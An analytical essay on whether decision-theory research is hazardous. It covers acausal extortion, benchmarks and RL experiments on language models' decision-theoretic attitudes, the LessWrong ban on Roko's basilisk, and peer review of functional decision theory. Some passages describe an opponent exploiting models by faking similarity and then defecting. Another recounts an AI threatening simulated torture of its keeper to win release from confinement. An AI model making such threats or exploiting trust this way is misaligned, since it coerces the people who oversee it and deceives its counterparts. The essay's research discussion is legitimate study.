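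None of this shows that publishing decision theory is harmful. The information-hazard management Kokotajlo suggests is for the AI, which would keep learning and reasoning in general but put off detailed thought about what hostile agents might do. Researchers have to understand the danger before they can build in this precaution. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each party may withdraw in response to what the others decide. Its author accepts that the delay would create new races but thinks they are manageable. Both ideas were developed in public. A further reason not to leave these problems for later, according to one researcher who works on them, is that humans might make bad decisions about commitments and lock them into early AI systems.

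*Acausal normalcy* takes a calmer view of acausal dealings in general. Critch thinks two civilisations that can never communicate could reach a deal more efficiently by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other than by simulating each other, including each other's simulations, as in the usual story. A proof can refer to itself without going on forever. He cites a theorem called Payor's lemma. Suppose that a group of agents will all cooperate if they can prove that a proof of their cooperation would be enough to bring it about. The lemma then implies that they do cooperate, and the derivation takes six lines.

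Critch also thinks that one-to-one trades matter less than norms that many civilisations could work out independently. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's home or, on a larger scale, before sending copies of oneself into their part of the universe. Civilisations could support such norms by refusing certain kinds of trade. On this view, someone who worries about a single extorter is considering an unusual case.

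This argument is reassuring, but much of it is a judgement about what most distant agents would be like. Dai asked why these agents would settle on norms when they could merge their goals. He added that if most civilisations lose control of their AI, most of the agents may be misaligned AI systems, whose preferences are even harder to guess. Critch answered that merging goals also needs rules about boundaries, since one party might exaggerate its preferences to get more out of the merger. Proofs that take little computation could presumably help an extorter as well as a cooperator. Critch also strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically, so his argument should reassure readers more than it reassures AI developers.

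### Tests on language models

Researchers can now observe how AI systems handle some of these problems. Much of the evidence comes from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions mostly written by Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions about Newcomb-like problems with objectively correct answers and 130 that probe which theory a model favours. Random guessing scores 40% on the first set.

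In early results from December 2024, Oesterheld and others found that models that did better on decision theory and general tests were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem, according to the LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*. All models may have shared a bias towards one-boxing, with the better ones simply better at acting on it. To check, the researchers compared models' understanding of a scenario with their attitude to the same scenario. General capability still predicted attitude after they controlled for understanding.

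In June 2025, another LessWrong user gave Newcomb's problem to the models of the time and found that all of them took one box. The post just mentioned describes the same test on models from early 2026, with the result given in its title. By August 2026 the capability questions had become too easy. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. AI systems already understand the basic theory, so keeping it quiet can no longer prevent whatever harm that understanding might cause.

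Later evidence supports the link between capability and attitude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation that the DTBench team says replicates the finding. The team also later found a correlation between capability and rejecting causal decision theory of 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 across all models. For Anthropic's flagship models, the release date predicts the attitude as well as capability does, so the cause could be almost anything that changed from one model to the next. The team says it doesn't know the cause, but readers have suggested training on text from LessWrong, training in games with other agents, and models copied from one another.

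It is also unclear how deep these attitudes go. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the default wording and one box when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think. Some of the benchmark's questions are also flawed. In one example, from a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card*, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the causal answer, but someone could say no without accepting causal decision theory. The benchmark also mostly can't distinguish evidential decision theory from functional or updateless theory, and these theories differ on some of the cases that matter for threats.

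The clearest evidence about what changes these attitudes comes from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, in which researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 in 32 games against copies of itself. In one game, two stallholders choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that stall gets 2 and the other loses 1.

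For each game, the researchers sampled 16 answers from the model, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. An answer that defects scores 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than one that cooperates in the same group, however many of the 16 cooperate. Training therefore favours defection, even though a group of all cooperators averages 1 point per answer and a group of all defectors averages 0.

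After 70 rounds of training in this game, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and 2 switched the other way. In 18 of 20 trials, Kimi said that it was irrational to cooperate with a copy, which it had never said before training. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials. The experimenters chose a set-up that would make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their products in games that directly mirror this one. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training pressure can change a model's decision theory without anyone publishing anything or intending the change.

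Kundu and colleagues told models how similar their opponent was and examined the models' reasoning traces. Most of the cooperation seems to have been self-interested. As similarity rose, the argument that a similar player would make the same choice became more common, appearing in up to 96% of traces. Concern for the welfare of both players seldom appeared. GPT-5.4 mini, which defected throughout, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100% similarity.

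The same study formalizes this reasoning. An arrangement is stable if no player gains by switching, assuming each other player would make the same switch with probability b. When b = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the stallholders' game, a stallholder who stops cooperating gets 0 if the other also stops and 2 if the other continues, for an average of 2(1 − b). Mutual cooperation gives each of them 1, so it is stable when b is at least one half.

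An opponent could exploit models that cooperate on the basis of similarity by passing itself off as similar and then defecting. Three of the nine models cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. Models also tended to judge other models as highly similar to themselves after reading those models' reasoning. This is probably the closest these results come to a concrete hazard, and it concerns gullibility more than extortion. Developers are more likely to fix this weakness if they have read about it.

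Greater capability doesn't make models more cooperative in general. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models played repeated games in which each could pay into a pot that everyone shared equally, and the reasoning models cooperated less. No model predicts or copies another in these games, so the result isn't about Newcomb-like problems, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable systems will bargain well.

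Publishing an article about decision theory could directly affect a future model's behaviour, because models learn from public text. If text from LessWrong did cause the shift away from causal decision theory, it may have made models better at cooperating with their copies, which some researchers want. It might also have made them more likely to carry out threats. None of these studies measured extortion or compared models trained with and without a particular piece of research. Such a comparison looks feasible, at least for published material.

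### Frightened and misled readers

The claim about distress doesn't depend on whether any threat would work, and it has a little direct evidence. The original case is the person at MIRI whose nightmares Roko reported. Roko's account is second-hand, and he said the person wished to remain anonymous. Years later, a LessWrong commenter wrote that the person seemed to feel very strong emotions and to be prone to anxiety and obsession. If so, the argument may have worsened an existing problem instead of creating a new one, which would still be a harm.

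Critch's evidence in *Acausal normalcy* is also second-hand. A few people told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they know. He now thinks most of this harm came from poor framing of the topic, especially too much attention to the worst possible trades. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though it would fit the case of the reader who found a reassuring article scarier than the fear it was meant to relieve.

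The best reports come from LessWrong's moderators and the worried users themselves, and they make it hard to doubt that some people suffer over these ideas. They don't show how many. About one new worried user a month is few for a large forum, but people frightened of a topic may also avoid posting about it. The reports also don't show whether these people would have been better off without the ideas, since someone prone to obsessive fear might have fixated on nuclear war or damnation instead. To find out, a researcher would need to compare readers with similar people who had never encountered the ideas, and no one appears to have done so.

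Some claims about the scale of the problem have even less support. A 2014 *Slate* article treated the basilisk as dangerous to people who accept the theories behind it, and other outlets repeated that LessWrong's users took it seriously. Their main evidence was the forum's moderation, including Yudkowsky's deletion of the post. The writer Gwern, a long-standing user, said that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and that people who confidently described the victims didn't know any. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that, as far as he knew, nobody had "actually been bitten by it", but he was talking about the extortion, not about whether the idea had distressed anyone.

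The ideas might also lead people to act badly. One LessWrong user worried about an AI that threatens to create and torture billions of simulations of its keeper unless the keeper releases it. He recalled that a similar argument had worked at least once in a role-playing exercise in which one person plays the AI and another guards it. This evidence is secondhand and comes from a game, but the threat could cause harm much more directly than Roko's, because the AI in this scenario already exists and can talk to its target. He concluded that people are safer if they have already heard the argument, since it works best on someone unprepared.

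A much more serious allegation concerns the Zizians, a small group with roots in the same online community. Some accounts say that its members took from timeless decision theory the lesson that one should never back down from a threat. Since early 2025, news reports have linked the group to several killings in the United States, and prosecutors have charged several people associated with it, some with murder. A charge is not proof, and even a conviction would not show that decision theory led someone to commit the crime.

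That lesson resembles the standard defence against acausal extortion, but it leaves out the conditions that make the defence work. Refusal deters a threatener who can predict it and who makes threats only when they expect to gain. In an ordinary dispute, the other side usually can't read a person's decision procedure and may not be making a calculated threat, so someone who always escalates often ends up in a fight without having deterred anyone. The theory may have given some members a reason for things they would not otherwise have done, or they may have used it to justify what isolation, anger or loyalty to the group had already led them to do. It is hard to tell which from news reports, and very many people have read the same material without hurting anyone. In any case, timeless decision theory had been public for well over a decade, so the case is little evidence about whether researchers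 should withhold new results.

### Ranking the claims

Distress is the best supported of the three claimed hazards. People have described it first-hand and moderators see it regularly, although nobody knows how common it is or how much of it the ideas cause. This evidence is a much stronger reason to present the subject carefully and help people who are frightened than to keep research secret.

The claim that publishing decision theory research could make AI systems worse bargainers or better extorters is the second best supported. Commitment races are a coherent problem that several capable people have failed to solve, and experiments show that models have decision-theoretic dispositions that training can change. But no one has shown that a published result has had either effect on an AI system, and some public work plausibly has the opposite effect. The claim's ranking could change quickly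 because researchers can test much of it on existing models.

The claim that knowledge makes a person a target has by far the weakest support. No case has been observed, and the argument for it requires a person to predict a mind that nobody has built. Its defenders can fairly say that the possible harm is far larger than a few sleepless nights, and whether that should outweigh such weak support depends on how one ought to act on very small probabilities. The claim is still speculative, and it was the first to lead people to suppress discussion of the subject.

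## What happened when LessWrong banned discussion of Roko's basilisk

Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong on 23 July 2010. Yudkowsky soon deleted it and banned discussion of the subject, and the ban lasted about five years. He wanted to keep people from learning about the idea, but it has since become one of the best-known things about the forum.

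### The post and the deletion

The "altruist's burden" was the strain on people who gave very large sums to reduce the risk of human extinction. Roko had written the day before about donors to the institute now called MIRI whose partners threatened to leave them over the money. His new post added the threat of punishment by a future AI and proposed a cheap way out, which was to firmly resolve to give any lottery winnings to AI research and then buy a ticket. Yudkowsky had argued on the forum for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which the ticket wins in some branch of the universe. Roko thought the plan would therefore fulfil the donor's side of the bargain.

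The AI in the post was the kind that Yudkowsky hoped someone would build. It would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. One commenter objected that threats of torture from such an AI were more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than more donations. Roko, who was arguing against building it, replied that he was on the mob's side. According to RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, he wanted the AI to have a different goal that ruled out threats against people trying to reduce the risk.

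RationalWiki is a site that debunks pseudoscience, and its editors are openly hostile to LessWrong. Even so, they write that the comments under Roko's post extensively refuted his argument, which matches the Alignment Forum entry's account that users generally rejected it. They also report that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in more danger.

In a comment, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He also gave what still looks like the best reply to the argument, which is to accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail. He then deleted the post and the whole discussion, including this reply. In a notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would justify removing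 it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped it was, and said he would also remove any further comments on the subject.

Roko deleted everything he had written on the forum and left. He came back briefly a few months later to say that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and put the probability of the harm at about 1 in 500. In protest, another user threatened to email right-wing bloggers whenever they saw Yudkowsky censor a post. The emails were meant to help get a harmful regulation passed, and so make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Yudkowsky followed his own advice to others and didn't give in.

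### How the ban became evidence of belief

A few months later, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's page on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that the forum had to censor it. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote, inferring this from Yudkowsky's reaction. The inference was wrong about most users but understandable. LessWrong users often posted far-fetched extrapolations of the forum's favourite ideas, and by RationalWiki's account, other users downvoted and ignored nearly all of them. This time the founder had shouted at the author and banned the topic, and outsiders who couldn't read the comments had little other evidence.

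LessWrong users couldn't correct the mistake on their own site because doing so would have broken the ban. RationalWiki's passage grew into a separate article, which remained the main source on the episode for several years. Its editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's AI programme. Other outlets repeated this version, in which the moral is that people should help build the AI. When Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, reviewed the coverage in 2015, he found that none of it cited anyone who had used the argument to raise money.

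Moderators periodically removed new discussions of the basilisk, which the editors of RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, say were generally full of counterarguments. LessWrong's members knew best why the argument fails, but frightened readers who had already met it could no longer find those reasons there. Some of them emailed RationalWiki for help, since it was almost the only place discussing the subject. Its editors responded with a long section of reassurance, and the site also hosted a copy of Roko's post.

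Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* names David Gerard as the article's primary author. The editor who started the article later wrote on LessWrong that no such emails had arrived since. People may have stopped writing for other reasons. The LessWrong moderator Raemon later had the impression that more analysis keeps some worried readers worried, but a ban doesn't help those readers either, because they already know the argument.

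Outsiders who weren't frightened by the basilisk could work out the rebuttals themselves. In June 2014 someone posted about it on the community site MetaFilter, under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). The post quoted RationalWiki, including its statement that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk wouldn't work but wouldn't explain why. Twenty-four minutes later, a commenter gave one of the standard objections, that an AI that punishes people for failing to help is no likelier than one that punishes them for helping, so the threat gives no reason to act either way. The same commenter thought that people who changed their lives over this sounded like "nuts". Yudkowsky had made much the same point about opposing AIs in the discussion he deleted. The commenter couldn't easily have learned that LessWrong users had seen the flaw four years earlier.

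The story reached a much larger audience a month later through David Auerbach's article in *Slate*, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach described Roko's AI as "somewhat malevolent", though Roko had meant a benevolent one, and he presented the argument as a choice between helping an evil AI and suffering. He quoted Yudkowsky's outburst at length but left out the rebuttal it contained, the sentence about ignoring blackmail. He correctly reported that Yudkowsky banned the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected such an AI to exist.

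Later that year, the popular web comic xkcd mentioned the basilisk. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, users noticed that people who searched for the term would find RationalWiki first. One suggested that LessWrong have a page explaining what its users actually thought. Another pointed out that banning a topic removes good information about it and so makes the bad information more visible.

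LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published a reference page that set out Roko's argument, the objections and the history. The page could only partly counter five years of other people's accounts. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, 323 respondents said they had read the argument in Roko's post and 314 on RationalWiki, compared with 234 on LessWrong's wiki. An academic article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's*, cites RationalWiki's copy as its source for the deleted post. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* calls the basilisk a "belief" and cites the ban in an attack on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote.

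### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky defended the deletion on Reddit in 2014, arguing that an unknown variant of Roko's argument might work even though Roko's didn't. He had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured for thinking about it had posted it on the public internet. He had immediately generalised from Roko's argument to a class of similar ones, and he thought none of them could do anybody any good. He saw no benefit to reading about the basilisk, so he held that "its probability of being true was irrelevant."

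He compared the case to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", the source of this use of "basilisk". In it, people spray-paint walls with an image that destroys the minds of those who see it. Decent people would clean the walls without waiting to find out whether the image worked.

Some of what he wrote in 2010 is hard to reconcile with this account. He told Roko that "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought," which sounds like a judgement on the thought Roko had posted. But he also wrote then that he doubted anyone foolish enough to think about such AIs in detail knew enough to be at risk, and that he wasn't sure he knew enough himself. These comments give his later explanation some support. He admitted that he should have said clearly at the time that his anger didn't mean he agreed with Roko.

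The defence is strong as a criticism of Roko. He took the danger seriously enough to regret learning of it, yet he exposed his readers to it anyway. His underlying point was that an AI which maximises the general good might do terrible things to individuals. Bensinger observed that Roko could have made this point with something like the trolley problem, the standard puzzle about killing one person to save several, which puts no reader at risk even on Roko's own assumptions.

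The claim that the post had no upside is harder to accept, because Roko was criticising a goal that people had proposed for a superintelligence, and a flaw in such a goal would be worth knowing about. A LessWrong user made this argument in the discussion of Bensinger's corrections, but thought the real problem lay in the decision theory and not in the goal.

Yudkowsky's defence also justifies deleting the post better than it justifies banning discussion, because it concerns showing the idea to people who haven't seen it. Many people had seen the post before he removed it, and more read copies afterwards. A good rebuttal would clearly have helped them, but the ban stopped people from posting one on LessWrong.

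Yudkowsky went further and wrote that experts on such hazards should, as a matter of professional ethics, never discuss them at all, "including describing why a particular proposal doesn't work". He argued that a clever reader who learns the flaw will know what to repair. He made this argument in a comment, written "with some reluctance", that explained some of the flaws.

If experts followed this rule, one with a decisive refutation would keep quiet, just like one with no answer at all, so other people couldn't infer from their silence whether the danger was real. In 2010 observers had to judge by Yudkowsky's tone, which was alarmed. Journalists, hostile wiki editors and others who don't accept the rule would keep talking, so public discussion would continue without the people who understood the subject best. The rule would also make the experts' own mistakes harder to correct. If Yudkowsky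 was wrong to think that this class of ideas contains real dangers, someone would have to discuss the ideas to show it.

The rule makes sense in some cases. Explaining that a homemade bomb won't go off because of its detonator tells the bomb-maker which part to replace. One of Yudkowsky's objections to the basilisk is a little like this. He said that nobody knows enough about a future AI for it to blackmail them, which tells a determined person what they would need to find out. But his advice to ignore blackmail applies to any AI that makes threats only because it expects to gain from them, regardless of the details of Roko's version, so publishing it gives little help to anyone trying to build a better threat. Yudkowsky could have kept the objection about missing knowledge to himself and put the advice at the top of the thread.

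### How much panic there was

Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, the post had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". The surviving statements from 2010 don't describe that much harm. The one person whose nightmares Roko reported was already worried before the post appeared, so the post can't have been the original cause. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky mentioned "at least some readers" but didn't say how many or how badly the post had affected them. RationalWiki's editors don't say how many worried emails they received.

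The best figures come from *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The survey's organiser included a whole section on the basilisk because he thought that one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation. Of 1,606 people who answered the question, 331 (21%) had felt some anxiety about it at some point, and 189 of those said that this was only because they worried about everything. A separate question asked for the longest time they had spent worrying:

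| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 |
| A day to a week | 80 |
| A month or more | 13 |

Respondents chose to take part six years after the post, and the people it upset most may have left the community or skipped the questions. The organiser checked for skipping and found only eight people who left the section's opening question blank and then answered the first question after the section. That check can't show how many people had stopped visiting LessWrong altogether. The answers are hard to reconcile with a forum in a panic, but some people were affected, since 13 reported a month or more of worry and four of them chose "years". RationalWiki's editors fairly cite the anxiety figures as evidence of "non-negligible ongoing concern", but they leave out how briefly most people worried.

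The survey also asked whether Roko's argument was correct, and 75 of 1,469 respondents (5%) said yes. This is only slightly more than the share of respondents who will agree with almost any absurd statement in a survey, and eight of the 75 had also said that they didn't know what the basilisk was. Another 339 (23%) said that the argument was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions don't apply. So the forum's critics were wrong to claim that users in general believed in the basilisk, but a sizeable minority thought the reasoning had some merit.

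When the organiser asked whether thought experiments like this one are dangerous, 53% of those who answered said no. The next most common answer, at 17%, was that they are socially dangerous because they make everybody involved look foolish.

### What one failed ban can show

The episode is a standard example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes it better known. The effect is named after Barbra Streisand, who made a photograph of her house famous by suing over it. People hear about suppression mainly when it fails, so neither case supports the conclusion that bans on discussion usually backfire.

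If moderators on various forums remove 1,000 alarming posts, the public eventually hears about 10 failures if 10 removals backfire and 900 if 900 do, but it hears about no successes in either case. The known examples therefore can't show how often removal works unless the total number of removals is also known. A LessWrong user made this point in 2015 and described a technology forum on Reddit where a moderators' program removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Even that example is known only because people eventually noticed. Another user pointed out that Yudkowsky had handled other explosive topics on LessWrong without any such scandal.

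The case is better evidence of how a ban can fail than of how often bans fail. RationalWiki's editor inferred from the ban that people on LessWrong believed the idea, and worried readers looked elsewhere for help. The records don't show what would have happened without the ban. The idea might have faded, as most odd posts on LessWrong did, but it was lurid enough to spread by itself, and Roko wasn't its only source. Stuart Armstrong had written on LessWrong in February 2010 about an AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its keeper, and in March about acausal blackmail. One user guessed that about as many people would have heard of the basilisk without the ban, with critics linking to the post as proof of what the forum believed.

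A LessWrong user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and RationalWiki's editors say that searches for it only took off in late 2012. The ban may have kept most of the public from hearing about the idea for two years, but it may also have created the mystery that later attracted them. The ban was probably the main reason the basilisk became famous, because so much of the coverage was about the ban, but nobody can say how much smaller the audience would otherwise have been.

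The way Yudkowsky handled the deletion may have mattered more than the deletion itself, since forums remove posts all the time and few people care. His tirade gave journalists something to quote and made the missing post seem worth looking for, and the continuing ban then kept his own side from explaining. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky had gone wrong either way. If it was plausible that someone could repair Roko's argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and if it wasn't, the ban was a poor way to teach people how to handle real hazards. Yudkowsky has conceded much of this. He said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and RationalWiki quotes him as calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake".

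A quiet deletion might not have worked either, since Roko was a respected and prolific contributor and other users were already discussing his post. The history of the ban also made people suspicious of later moderation. In 2014 Yudkowsky banned people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, including some who had taken part in threads about the *Slate* article. He explained that he had been removing everyone whose comments he considered stupid, not just people who mocked the basilisk. One banned person had spent months wondering what they had done wrong, and another user called the timing "awfully coincidental".

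The basilisk's fame may also have made it harder to study the decision theory behind it. Bensinger complained that journalists' joking tone gave the impression that only forum users discuss problems like Newcomb's, although academic decision theorists have argued about them for decades. One anonymous respondent to the 2016 survey thought that the fixation on how ridiculous the basilisk was had stopped most people, on LessWrong and elsewhere, from thinking about more plausible ideas involving acausal trade. This is only one person's opinion, but if it is right, the ban helped discourage research that might have shown whether any of the variants Yudkowsky feared could work.

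## How withholding reduces criticism and correction

LessWrong's ban silenced people who had already seen Roko's argument and knew what was wrong with it. When researchers withhold a result, the people who might find its mistakes never see it. This matters more in decision theory than in most subjects because experiments can settle so little. For example, no measurement will show that an agent ought to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists depend on other people to think of cases their theory handles badly, point out earlier work on the same idea, or notice that a key term has no clear meaning. Authors are especially bad at noticing unclear terms in their own work because they know what they meant.

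Functional decision theory has been public since 2017, so there is a record of what its critics found and what came of it.

### What a referee found

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper to a philosophy journal, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed it. Referees usually keep their reports private, but Schwarz published an edited version of his in *On Functional Decision Theory* because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining attention within it. He had recommended another round of major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round and still had serious problems.

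Much of the report is about a missing definition. Under the theory, an agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output. That procedure is a mathematical function, so she has to suppose something mathematically false, such as that 7 is even. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and they listed this as an open problem. Schwarz noted that mathematicians do reason from false assumptions in proofs by contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. If the theory worked that way, supposing that the procedure's output was to take both boxes would imply both that the opaque box was empty and that it held a million dollars, so the theory couldn't guide her choice.

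The same gap undermined Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they could adapt a representation theorem that Joyce had proved for causal decision theory. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Joyce's theorem requires the agent's probabilities to stay coherent when she supposes something. An agent who is certain of basic arithmetic and supposes a mathematical falsehood has contradictory beliefs, so Schwarz doubted that the theorem would carry over.

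He also found that the paper failed to cite two closely similar earlier proposals, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. And he gave a counterexample. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably have had none and she wouldn't exist, which she would like even less than being miserable. So she has the child if she follows the theory, whereas a causal decision theorist in her position would decline and have a much better life.

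One reader replied that the story is impossible, because the first ancestor in the line would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the father's choice only has to be likely to match the daughter's. He conceded that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, and that he couldn't prove from neutral premises that someone should pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin.

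A careful reader can check whether a paper defines its central operation and whether a theorem it relies on applies, though refereeing can't settle a disagreement about whether to pay the blackmailer. Here the authors had missed problems with both the definition and the theorem's application.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects to the theory's advice in a case where an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the agent would choose right. The agent is the only person left in the universe,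 so she has no reputation to protect.

Under functional decision theory, she should take the left box. The reason comes from comparing the two policies before the predictor has done anything. An agent who would take the left box finds a bomb there once in 10²⁴ cases, so if burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, her policy costs D/10²⁴ dollars on average. An agent who would take the right box always pays $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶.

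MacAskill thinks this is absurd because the agent can see the bomb. Functional decision theory violates a principle he proposes, called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result.

Abram Demski, a coauthor of several MIRI papers, had commented on a draft, and MacAskill discusses one of his comments in the final version. Demski thinks the theory should be judged by expected utility before the agent observes anything, according to the beliefs that define the problem. By that standard, an agent who burns is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. MacAskill found it striking that the paper never mentions this standard. In reply, Demski agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining the "fair" problems in which it says the theory does best. He added that some of the vagueness was deliberate,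 since the theory's name was meant to cover a family of theories.

MacAskill made a mistake too. He argued that by Demski's standard, someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches should order avocado even after finding that she prefers hummus. Demski pointed out that the best policy by her earlier beliefs is to order whichever she turns out to prefer.

Another commenter asked what the simulated agent sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, the real agent can take the left box when it looks safe and the right box when it doesn't, as updateless decision theory also recommends. If the simulation does see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish agent would then take the right box, because the left box will kill her if she is real, and her choice does her no harm if she is simulated. Updateless decision theory can't give that answer, because it ranks whole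 histories of the world with no way to mark one person in them as "me". The commenter accepted that this version of MacAskill's argument works against applying the theory to humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not against using it for an AI built without them.

In response to the objection, a defender of functional decision theory spelled out a standard that the paper had left unstated. The objection also revealed a kind of agent for whom a closely related theory gives the wrong answer, though it didn't change what functional decision theory recommends in MacAskill's case. Both points are useful to anyone deciding whether to build an AI that uses such a theory, and both came from public argument over a published paper.

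MacAskill also attacked the idea that two physical processes can run the same procedure, which Yudkowsky and Soares had illustrated with two calculators. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two are doing the same sum if the sign means "positive" abroad, but different sums if it means "negative" there. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which, so it is also unclear when the theory applies. Demski called this a big challenge but argued that it is a problem for other theories too.

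The gap remains. A June 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, criticizes the theory as too underspecified to give real recommendations, much as Schwarz had. Outside review can find such a gap without anyone being able to fill it.

### From workshop to journal

A second paper on functional decision theory did pass peer review. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* at a philosophy workshop, with an abstract saying that causal and evidential decision theory "both face fatal counterexamples". MIRI wrote in *New paper* (2017) that functional decision theory gained more utility than all earlier theories in every case the paper considered. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, Levinstein and Soares edited the paper for the *Journal of Philosophy* in November 2019. The published abstract (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) omits the word "fatal"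 and says that the rival theories face "counterexamples".

The authors may have toned the sentence down in response to a referee, or they may have done it on their own. Schwarz had complained that the other paper treated causal and evidential theory as if everyone agreed they were faulty, which their defenders dispute. A copy of the paper labelled for the journal still has "fatal", so the change probably came late. Either way, a leading philosophy journal was willing to publish MIRI's decision theory once the authors had spent a few years on it.

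### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, arranged a more systematic review when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked for some of MIRI's best recent results, received five, and recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to help its own advisers judge them. Four of the results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, one was about programs that reason about their own proofs, and none was about decision theory itself.

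The work on probabilities is relevant to the gap Schwarz later pointed out. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, gives the example of an AI playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The AI has to consider both "I cooperate" and "I defect", but it is a deterministic program, so one of these is mathematically impossible. It therefore needs sensible probabilities for impossible statements.

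The most useful criticism concerned a paper on learning to predict the results of long computations. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer says that errors in the proof of a key lemma meant that nobody could yet tell whether the main result was valid. One step used a formula for the probability that a running total reaches a limit. The formula holds only for a limit fixed in advance, but the proof used one that depended on chance. The reviewer showed the problem by setting the limit equal to the total. The total then always reaches the limit, so the probability is 1, but the formula gives a smaller number. The proof also treated certain quantities as depending only on earlier observations, and assumed without proof that they formed a Markov chain.

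The reviewer thought the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares admitted the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, posted clarifications about the earlier observations and the Markov chain, and MIRI added them to the online paper. Soares's reply doesn't mention the problem with the limit.

Before the reviews came in, Soares correctly predicted a cool reception, putting the chance that outside reviewers would rate this paper "good" at only 8%. But he also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone said the result was incorrect, typos aside. MIRI's researchers predicted how outsiders would see their work better than they judged whether the proof was complete.

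Reviewers make mistakes too. One thought this was the only paper to study unbounded delays in feedback, but the reviewer who found the errors cited earlier work on such delays and said the paper misdescribed some of it. The same reviewer asked why the authors hadn't tried a simple standard method. Soares replied that the paper contains an example built to show that the method fails.

Open Philanthropy considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive overall, except for the paper on self-reasoning programs. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered.

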